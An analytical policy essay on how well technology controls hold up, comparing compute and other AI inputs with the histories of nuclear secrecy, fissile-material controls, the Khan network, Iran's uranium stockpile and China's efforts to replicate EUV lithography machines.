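An input is excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect everyone else, and two users cannot use the same computing capacity at once. Any number of people can use a published algorithm at once, and no one can exclude them. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

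Quantifiability means that inspectors can measure the input. They can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

Supply chain concentration means few firms make the input. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on ASML's EUV machines.

The researchers scored the inputs to AI on each property, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

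| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are judgments, for which the researchers give reasons but no scale. The ordering is still believable, because only an unusual weighting of the four properties would rank data or algorithms as easier to control than chips. Three of the properties describe whether an input can be seen, counted and withheld, and the fourth concerns its suppliers. None concerns cost, so an input could score high on all four and still become cheaper every year, as compute does.

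Talent, by contrast, shows that an input can be costly and still be a poor target for controls. Skilled AI researchers take many years to train and are expensive to hire, and no one knows how to build a frontier model without them. But officials cannot measure a researcher's ability as they can a chip's speed, and citation counts depend on the field and favour older scientists. Governments can grant or refuse visas and pay for training, but rights to privacy and to freedom of thought and association rightly limit how much further they can go. Researchers can withhold their own labour more easily than a government can. Employees at Google, for example, protested against Project Maven, a military contract, and the company withdrew from it.

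Even compute is less visible than its scores suggest. Satellite pictures can show a data centre but not what its machines are computing, and most large data centres run ordinary software. To find out what is being computed, a government needs reports from the owner, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy. If developers learn to split one training run across many small sites, the buildings will be harder to identify as well. Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud companies check who their large customers are and report very large jobs. This could work at home and in friendly countries, but a hostile government has no reason to pass such reports on.

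Withholding an input also becomes harder once the supplier has delivered it. Dallas compares two Chinese companies that depended on American suppliers, which held around 90 per cent of the market for chip-design software and for several types of chip-making machine. Huawei licensed the design software, which its suppliers could stop providing at once, and its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021. The chip manufacturer SMIC already had its machines and could keep using them. Its quarterly revenue rose from 5.8 billion yuan in late 2019 to 13 billion three years later, partly because Huawei and other Chinese firms under controls had to buy from it. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei lost access to foreign chip factories and Google's software at the same time. Still, a control on a durable machine mainly affects future purchases.

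### Few suppliers, and their willingness to refuse

A small group of suppliers is easier to coordinate than a large one, but each supplier also has more to gain by selling what the others withhold. In three of the four industries that the Defense Science Board task force studied, some companies had been selling know-how that their competitors treated as secret, attracted by large cash payments and exclusive access to state-controlled markets. Jet engines had seemed to be the exception, which the task force attributed to the very small number of suppliers, the long development cycle and the large investment a new engine needs. The argument for controlling expensive inputs relies on these same traits. But the task force added that, after a recent incident, engine makers appeared to respond to such offers as companies in the other industries did.

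Governments were no more reliable. According to the task force, strategic technology had reached communist countries through exceptions that CoCom approved, through loose readings of its lists and perhaps through deliberate violations. Some member countries' laws covered products but not technical data.

Threats to punish defectors, the usual reply to this concern, work only while the leading supplier's contribution is hard to replace, so they cannot make up for a fall in outsiders' costs. The task force proposed that any CoCom country that let a breakthrough technology through should receive no further strategic know-how from the United States. American rules have since gone further and now cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, which gives those companies a reason to remove that technology from their products. Dallas cites a report that even KLA, an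 American maker of chip equipment, had considered doing so.

### Compute and uranium

People who want to control compute often point to uranium, because governments have restricted the material for bombs for decades. Sastry and colleagues compare the two in an appendix. Miners extract ore, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or weapons material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that may be useful or dangerous. Both processes are long and expensive, and both have a measure of quality, which is the degree of enrichment for uranium and operations per watt for chips. Compute has an advantage as a target for controls because some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59.

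The researchers add that the parallel is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium. A data centre then corresponds to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to the enriched uranium. The comparison is weakest for the model, because anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that training produced, can copy them and skip the training, while nobody can copy a kilogram of enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limitation. They also note that chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot detect them as they can nuclear material.

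Critics of the analogy disagree about whether compute is excludable. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the idea outright, arguing that smugglers have moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, that the dominance of a few firms is temporary, and that better algorithms can replace some of the hardware. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, grant that both technologies need finite physical inputs. They put the American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds.

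Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "excludable". For Sastry and colleagues, an input is excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. The AI Frontiers commentators ask whether a group of suppliers can permanently keep it from a determined state. Chips can be excludable in the first sense without being excludable in the second. The commentators also contrast chips with nuclear technology's "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". This somewhat misplaces the scarcity, which lies less in the ore than in enrichment and reprocessing plants, which a determined state can build.

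The objection about civilian use is stronger. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so a supplier can offer nuclear power and withhold the dangerous steps. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on roughly these terms. AI has no such dividing line, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for weapons, and inspectors have to check that it does not. But a threshold on training compute provides no comparable way to check a project's purpose, because it measures only the project's size.

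A restriction on a general-purpose good is also more expensive for the country that imposes it. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, as the AI Frontiers commentators note, while businesses in nearly every sector can use AI. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy accounts for 10 per cent of American output, and they attribute much of its growth to the freedom to compute without asking permission. They propose controlling only the chips in large data centres, a tiny fraction of all chips, and leaving consumer hardware alone. In early 2024 a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million at cloud prices, far beyond the budget of any university laboratory. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a threshold that covers few companies at first will cover many more as the industry grows. If that happens, the control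 becomes more expensive for the supplier countries' own economies each year, and they may abandon it before the target finds a way around it.

The commentators also argue that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, while even a crude bomb transforms a state's position. They take this as a reason to abandon the nuclear model, but it arguably favours controls on compute, because a control that stops only half the chips a rival wants still leaves the rival worse off.

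Hatz (2025) defends the comparison differently in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her selection favours this result. She left out works that made no recommendations or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so most of the researchers she included had presumably found the comparison worthwhile before they began.

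None of these uses helps show how long a control would last. The comparison could show that only if compute resembled fissile material in price and in the quantity needed, and its own advocates say it does not. The nuclear record is better evidence about verification. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker's analysis of nuclear arms control concludes that checking compliance with an AI agreement could be about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods in time. That supports the premise about seeing and counting, but not the premises about cost.

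### Costs that nobody has tried to lower

An input's cost may look fixed only because nobody has yet had a reason to lower it. Buyers who can get the input from a reliable supplier at a tolerable price have little reason to spend years developing an alternative. The price history that officials consult before imposing a control comes from that period, and the control then gives buyers a reason to develop alternatives. Dallas observes that China had long talked of technological self-reliance, but American technology was so affordable and easy to buy that firms had few incentives to act on the talk.

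A control can also remove an obstacle to the adoption of an alternative. An open-source platform such as RISC-V needs many users before it is worth improving, and each firm would rather wait for others to adopt it first. Export controls may push many Chinese firms towards the platform at once, giving it the users it lacked. A forecast based on past adoption would then be too low, because it would leave out the effect of the control itself.

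One partial test of whether an input will stay expensive is to ask who was already trying to reduce its cost, and how hard. A flat cost is much stronger evidence if rich buyers have spent decades and large sums trying to bring it down than if a single supplier served satisfied customers. By this test, controls on compute should bring fewer surprises than controls on most inputs. Sastry and colleagues remark that developers already had very strong incentives to find more efficient algorithms, since every gain lets them do more with the chips they have, so a control adds only somewhat to the pressure. The compute needed for a fixed capability was falling fast before there were any controls.

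Decades of failed attempts to make an input cheaper are weak evidence that no expensive substitute exists. Commercial buyers look for cheaper methods, so they abandon one that works but costs five times as much. A government that has lost access to the existing method may be willing to pay that much, and it may find that engineers elsewhere explored the alternative years ago and dropped it as unprofitable. SMIC, for example, uses older machines to make 7-nanometre chips, which Dallas judges commercially unviable without the state support that China has been willing to give.

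Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review controls on compute at least once a year to find items they have missed and items that anyone can now buy. Regulators would notice a falling market price fairly quickly this way, but they would be much less likely to detect a state laboratory that has worked on a replacement for eight years without yet producing one.

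## Fissile material and nuclear weapon designs

Governments have tried for about eighty years to keep others from getting nuclear weapon designs and fissile material. Few technology controls have lasted as long. Secrecy about designs failed first, and one of the laboratories that relied on it helped show how weak it was.

### Three physicists and a magazine

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States, asked two physicists to design a bomb without using any secrets. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden, another recent PhD, joined a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records.

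The physicists could use the open literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody gave away an answer through a facial expression. After three person-years they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's summary report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion. Nobody built the weapon, so the evidence that it would have worked is the judgment of experts who had built other weapons.

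The records also include an estimate that the imaginary country's plutonium plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. According to the summary report, plutonium production was the major expense of the whole weapon. The country's fictional treasury ruled that it could afford only one kind of fissile material. If secrecy had made the design ten times as laborious, the physicists would have needed thirty person-years, about as much labor as a plant with 300 employees uses in five weeks.

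The three physicists' success may not generalize. Frank put them in the top quarter of American PhDs in the subject and doubted that three others picked at random would have succeeded. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not, and they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test. Secrecy may therefore still slow a weaker team or one attempting a more advanced weapon. The US Department of Energy apparently agrees, since it still redacts even the list of published works that the three consulted.

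Fifteen years later the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, whatever the sources. Judge Warren (1979) recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that his court temporarily barred publication on 9 March 1979. He then granted a longer injunction because, as *U.S. v. The Progressive* quotes him, a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that other newspapers meanwhile published the information and the government gave up. The magazine printed the article that November.

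The injunction delayed one magazine by about eight months but did not stop anyone else from working out the same idea. Still, the disclosure seems to have done little harm. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs, but both had already been producing their own fissile material for years.

The Soviet case is better evidence that material matters more than the design. Soviet spies had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945. Although the Soviet Union was one of the world's most powerful states, it did not test its first bomb, a close copy, until August 1949, because it first had to build a reactor and produce enough plutonium.

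### How control settled on the material

American officials had reached a similar view by early 1946. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, asked a board under David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity corporation, to propose a system of international control. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was its leading scientist. The board expected the science to spread whatever governments did. It therefore proposed that nations carry out safe nuclear activities under licence, and that an international authority own and run the dangerous ones: mining uranium, producing fissile material and making weapons.

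The Acheson-Lilienthal board did not trust inspection alone, because inspectors would have to guess at the intentions of any country that ran its own enrichment plant and promised to use it peacefully. The board proposed barring countries from owning such plants, so that finding one would be enough to prove a violation. The Soviet Union rejected a revised version of the plan at the United Nations, and governments ended up with roughly what the board had warned against, national plants under international inspection.

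The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out these inspections. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has obliged every member without nuclear weapons to place all its nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. To decide how much missing material matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is in a form ready for weapons use. Critics have long argued that the thresholds are too high because an experienced designer needs less. Still, inspectors can weigh and measure uranium and check the result against a ledger, and they have no comparable way to account for ideas.

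The ledger covers only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large undeclared enrichment programme, part of it at a site they had visited regularly. One of its methods was a wartime American technique that the United States had dropped as too wasteful for producing bomb material, but Iraq was willing to pay for the waste. The discovery led to the suppliers' 1992 dual-use list, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to places a state has not declared.

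Both reforms addressed a weakness that Iraq had already exploited, and they changed what the supplier governments controlled. Uranium and reactors had been fairly simple to restrict because they had few non-nuclear uses. Ordinary manufacturers also buy the equipment on the 1992 list, so officials have to pick out the few dangerous orders from a large legitimate trade.

### A fixed quantity and a falling cost

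Physics largely sets the amount of fissile material that a bomb needs. Better designers can reduce it somewhat, but not year after year. The premise that the required quantity does not shrink therefore fits fissile material better than it fits any AI input, but the premise that the cost does not fall fits it less well. Coal is almost the reverse, because its price hardly changed over a century while power plants became far more efficient at using it.

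Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the cost of enriching uranium has fallen so far that technology controls no longer hold back most states. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, reproduces his central comparison. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a gas centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

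The contrast is partly due to scale, because Oak Ridge could supply far more than one bomb a year. The Livermore estimate is a fairer comparison. Its $60 million plants would have supplied five to ten weapons a year. In 2014 prices, $60 million from the mid-1960s is somewhat more than $400 million, so each bomb's worth of yearly capacity would have cost between $40 million and $85 million, compared with Kemp's $20 million. On these figures, the unit cost fell by only a factor of two to four in nearly fifty years, or 1.5 to 3 per cent a year, while the cost of the smallest useful programme fell about twentyfold, or 6 to 7 per cent a year.

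Both numbers are rough, since they compare plutonium with uranium and a laboratory's estimate with a professor's. But they suggest that fissile material did stay fairly expensive per kilogram while the cost of starting to make it fell sharply. The cost per kilogram matters to a country that wants hundreds of weapons, while the start-up cost matters to one that wants three or four. By the formula given earlier, a control that multiplied the start-up cost tenfold would add about 35 years at this rate, which is long for a technology control but probably too short for a policy meant to be permanent.

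The fall in costs was also uneven. Most of it came in one step, when engineers made the centrifuge work, and a forecast based on 1940s costs would have missed it. According to Kemp, the technology that a weapons programme needs has barely changed since, but ordinary states have become better at making things. This is an instance of growth in the target's means. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. By then, machine tools that only a few countries had in the 1950s had become common.

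The centrifuge also made enrichment easier to hide. Oak Ridge was both expensive and conspicuous because it was large and used a lot of electricity. A small centrifuge plant has neither feature, and Kemp considers a secret one enormously difficult to detect. The centrifuge therefore weakened both the premise that enrichment would stay expensive and the premise that it would stay visible. A government that expects an expensive input to stay visible should ask what makes it visible, because a cheaper process may well remove that feature too.

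In 1999 the United States Enrichment Corporation abandoned the US programme to enrich uranium with lasers, a promised shortcut, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. The method was probably hard, given that such rich and patient sponsors gave it up. A weapons programme might still adopt it, because such a programme would not need to make a profit.

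### Twenty countries

Kemp's stronger evidence comes from his historical study of 21 centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. He interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, and drew on formerly secret American and British studies of how hard the technology was to master. Most of the programmes without foreign help succeeded, which is evidence that a state can build centrifuges without imports. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, cites Kemp's article as showing that 13 of the twenty countries succeeded with no outside assistance. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives a count of 14 that succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, a level Kemp thought many or most developing countries could now reach.

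He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or any material that suppliers could refuse to export. On this view, existing controls would not have stopped most of the programmes he studied, and policy should focus instead on why states want nuclear weapons.

The weakest part of Kemp's argument is the inference from twenty countries to nearly all states. The twenty are not a random sample, because a government with no engineers to spare probably never starts a centrifuge programme and so does not appear among the failures. Several of the successes, such as Italy and Sweden, were industrial countries. Kemp makes an exception for states that cannot run a research programme, naming Libya and possibly Iraq, where internal politics and bureaucracy seem to have held the programmes back. It is hard to predict how many other states would turn out like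 Libya.

He does not want to abolish the controls. Nextgov reports that they still make it harder to obtain high-performance centrifuges and to produce fissile material by other methods. Jenkins adds that controls force a state to develop its own centrifuges and spend time finding its mistakes. He also notes that Niels Bohr and Oppenheimer warned in the 1940s that technology controls would be a temporary hurdle.

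### What the Khan network sold

A state can skip some development work by buying stolen designs. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company. He used them in Pakistan's programme and later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the network slowed most of its customers down, contrary to the usual account that it made the bomb easier to get.

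The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They also did not explain the designers' choices, and Montgomery stresses the lack of this unwritten know-how, or tacit knowledge. Pakistan had been working on a simpler centrifuge but dropped it for Khan's, which meant changing all its enrichment plans. Kemp estimates that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, while simpler home-grown designs took two years on average. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poor but could not test a new design until 2009.

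The purchases also exposed the buyers, because all the customers needed similar parts and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked components from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had it intercepted. What they learned about the machines later helped sabotage Iran's plants, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. Supplier governments then tightened export controls again, as they had after Iraq. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

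That is somewhat overstated. The six-year figure does not show how fast Libya would have moved without Khan. A state that could not assemble a centrifuge from imported parts might never have built one without his help, and Montgomery observes that states seeking help are often the least able to use it. North Korea also fits the argument poorly, because it chose the better of Khan's designs and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. Montgomery rightly notes that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not bring that test forward. But enrichment has since added to North Korea's arsenal, and controls have not achieved much if the arsenal keeps growing.

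Kemp and Montgomery also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If a state needs two years to build a modest machine of its own design but six to build a sophisticated one from stolen plans, then the plans slowed the state down, as Montgomery holds, and a determined and competent state hardly needs foreign suppliers, as Kemp holds. Export controls might even speed up such a state by steering it away from the complicated imported machine. They work best on governments that want a shortcut because they doubt their own engineers, and it is partly luck that several of the most worrying governments were of this kind.

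Montgomery expects the same obstacles to limit the effect of newer technologies such as 3-D printing, which might one day make centrifuge parts from a digital file. The file is easy to send, but printing the parts still takes skilled operators and special powders. Some of these powders are already under export control, and an unusual order could alert an intelligence agency. He finds no evidence so far that 3-D printing has increased the risk of proliferation. A new technology could still speed proliferation even if an earlier one did not, but centrifuges took decades to spread even after their principles were public.

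### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. That same year, the Defense Department predicted eight new nuclear powers, for a total of twelve, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). There are nine today. Proliferation has also slowed. Gheorghe counts two states that built a bomb in the late Cold War. For the period from then to 2014, Gheorghe counts one state that acquired nuclear weapons and one that gave them up.

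A shortage of fissile material can't easily explain why more countries don't have nuclear weapons, because the number of countries that could make the material has grown much faster than the number with weapons. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but built no bombs. Controls had already failed to keep them from developing the means to make the material, so something else stopped them from building weapons.

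Most countries without nuclear weapons probably did not want them enough to build them. Montgomery thinks that a lack of strategic motive kept Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany at the stage of exploring the idea, and Brazil and Argentina at a limited effort. Kemp told MIT News that most capable states seem content to have the option, and value good economic and political relations with the United States and others more than an arsenal. Nearly all have also promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons.

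However, motive is hard to observe and depends partly on cost. A government is more likely to decide that it does not need a bomb if building one would take ten years and a large part of its budget. The Defense Department's 1963 list of reasons for restraint began with cost, followed by lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions and moral pressure. Material controls could have worked in the 1960s and 1970s by discouraging governments from ever making a serious attempt, and a history of weapons programmes would include hardly any evidence of such cases.

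Jenkins gives most of the credit to the treaty. He counts only nine members that have engaged in secret nuclear activities or are suspected of it, and says that all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. This is hard to reconcile with North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty probably reassures neighbours who would otherwise arm against each other, but it is less useful against a government that is prepared to leave.

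Alliances also affect whether countries seek nuclear weapons, and a task force at Harvard's Belfer Center treats American security commitments as one factor in allies' decisions. A country under another's protection has less need of its own weapons and more to lose by seeking them. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for defence, to give up work towards plutonium production. Washington used these relationships to enforce material controls, so the effects of alliances and controls are hard to separate in these cases.

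Detection and force are used against the few governments that pursue nuclear weapons anyway. Detection alone does not stop them, but it gives other states time to bargain, sabotage or attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The 1981 bombing may have hardened Iraq's determination, and the enrichment programme that inspectors found ten years later was much larger and better hidden than the reactor project.

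Lack of motive is probably the most common reason countries do not have the bomb. Material control, detection and force delayed a much smaller number that did want it. The effects of these three are nearly impossible to separate, because a slow programme gives spies longer to find it and air forces longer to strike. The number of nuclear states is therefore weak evidence of how long a control on fissile material lasts. The countries that sought the bomb provide better evidence, and Iran is the most recent of them to test the controls.

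### Iran's uranium in late 2026

Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings from Khan's suppliers in 1987 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. Supply controls do not account for all of that 34-year gap. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, and a 2015 agreement, now defunct, limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent. Iran has always denied seeking a bomb. Despite sanctions, export controls and sabotage, it produced 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent usual in weapons.

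At 60 per cent enrichment, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, though he added that this does not mean Iran has one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. If the test for nuclear material is whether a state has enough for a few weapons, as suggested, the attempt to deny Iran the input had failed before any bombing.

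In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be working, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. The heavy fighting wound down in April without a settlement.

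Inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost daily before the first attack. In November 2026 they could not confirm the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, nor of another 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium at lower enrichment, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In the preceding quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The agency's report of 13 November states that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency therefore does not know whether Iran has diverted any.

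At least one enrichment plant is also unaccounted for. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and they have never seen it. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that diplomats suspect the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but its exact location and condition remain unknown. The US State Department now offers $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work.

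Diplomatic pressure has not restored access. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025 but put off reporting it to the Security Council for more than a year. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the referral in September 2026, and the board adopted it. The four countries said that Iran had prevented all inspection in the field during the latest reporting period, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, and that Iran had put sites underground because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

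The attacks may nevertheless have delayed Iran's nuclear program. According to an Asharq Al-Awsat report on his November statement, Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. His inspectors have not been inside, so he could judge only by what is visible from outside. Bombing a plant raises the cost of producing more enriched uranium. It does much less about uranium that is already enriched, because the owner has paid for the enrichment and a stock of a few hundred kilograms is easy to move. The most valuable thing the attacks put at risk may have been the IAEA's record of that stock. Before June 2025 the agency knew the stock's size to a fraction of a kilogram, but it has been unable to check for some 18 months.

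Iran is not known to have built a weapon from this material. It may lack the will, fear another attack, or be unable to reach the stock under the rubble, and none of these explanations depends on the price of enrichment.

### Groups without a state

Even if a small plant costs only $20 million, money is probably the least of a terrorist group's difficulties. The group would also need dozens of technicians, years of trial and error and a site where nobody disturbs them. Libya had a government, oil revenue and Khan's catalogue, and it still did not succeed. The fall in cost that Kemp describes applies to organisations that can run a research programme undisturbed, which very few groups can do.

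A group would therefore have to steal fissile material or receive it from a state. The cost of production hardly matters to such a group, and the control consists of guards, locks and accurate records at the places that already hold the material. Selden, one of the three physicists, thought decades later that a terrorist group that had somehow obtained the material could develop a nuclear weapon if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. The National Security Archive still calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation, which is doubtful for a capable state but much more convincing for everyone else.

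The two kinds of target are connected, because every state that learns to enrich uranium creates another stock that somebody has to guard. A control on production that only delays states may still protect against terrorists by keeping the number of stocks small. Losing track of Iran's 440.9 kilograms is worrying even to people who believe its government will never build a bomb, because a small fraction of that amount would be enough to matter to a thief.

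## EUV lithography machines and the attempts to rebuild them

The gas centrifuge gave states a small and fairly cheap way to make an input that nobody would sell them. China has found nothing comparable for EUV lithography. It has never been able to buy an EUV machine, and it is trying to rebuild them almost part by part. By late 2026 it had a prototype that could make EUV light, but no public report said the prototype had made a working chip.

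### How the machine prints a chip

The machine makes its light from molten tin. A nozzle sends tiny droplets through a vacuum chamber, where a laser hits each one twice, as Hardwareluxx's *Lichtquelle zur Chipfertigung* explains. The first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, and the second turns the disc into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off the EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. The laser delivers tens of thousands of watts to the tin to produce a few hundred watts of light.

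Glass and air both absorb this light, so the machine sends it through a vacuum and focuses it with curved mirrors instead of lenses. A large mirror near the plasma collects part of the light, and several others direct it to the mask, which is itself a mirror carrying the circuit pattern. A last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the wafer. Each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent remains after ten reflections, which is why the source has to be so powerful.

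The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. Hardwareluxx describes one from the German company Zeiss that is a metre across and must be no rougher than 20 picometres, about a tenth of the width of an atom. The exploding tin throws off vapour and droplets that can settle on the collecting mirror and spoil it. A stream of hydrogen helps keep the tin away, but engineers must then manage the hydrogen.

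One moving stage carries the wafer and another carries the mask. Because the machine shrinks the mask's pattern fourfold, the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer, and the two must stay synchronized to within a nanometre or two. If one layer of the chip is slightly out of line with the layer beneath it, the circuit does not connect.

### Why it is hard to copy

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) report in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers across all its products. Their study, a joint project of the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the online publication The Substrate, is the most careful public attempt to estimate when China will have its own machines.

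Some of these suppliers have no equal. Zeiss alone makes the optics, and Trumpf, another German company, makes the laser. ASML bought Cymer, which makes the light source, in 2013, and it owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors. Its contracts forbid core suppliers to sell EUV parts to anyone else. ASML would want to keep these parts from a competitor even if no government asked it to, so the control on EUV has private support that most export controls lack.

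Even with a complete set of parts, engineers would have to get the machine working with masks, the thin films that keep dust off them, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. ASML and its customers adjusted all this together over many years. Low and colleagues report that TSMC's head of EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team", and that TSMC, Intel and Samsung bought shares in ASML to keep the work going. When a wafer is faulty, the cause may be the lithography machine or any step before or after it, and engineers who have never run an advanced factory are worse at telling which.

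ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001. It then took nearly two decades and billions of euros before a customer produced commercial chips with the technology in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Canon and Nikon of Japan, which had once dominated lithography, also tried to build EUV machines but gave up because of the difficulty and expense, according to Xataka's *ASML advierte*.

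This fits the Bucy task force's view that detailed know-how matters more than the product. In a 2021 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seven semiconductor specialists rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines for reverse engineering combined. The sample is very small, but the Chinese project's own recruitment supports their view.

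### A dearer machine and cheaper computing

An immersion DUV machine costs nearly $90 million and the most advanced EUV machines cost more than $200 million, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Reuters puts the price of an EUV machine at about $250 million. The newest type, High-NA, collects light over a wider angle to print finer patterns. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, priced it at about $380 million in March 2025. By September 2026 an EUV machine could cost around $400 million, according to the *Financial Times* as cited in Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*.

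Prices for EUV machines have also risen since the ban began. *Chip Wars Update*, from the Chinese business newsletter kdwalmsley, values the sale that the Dutch government stopped in 2019 at $150 million. The source is weak, but if its figure is right, the price rose by roughly 9 per cent a year to $250 million in 2025. Over the same six years, computing power per dollar would have increased about eightfold at the rate Pilz, Heim and Brown measured.

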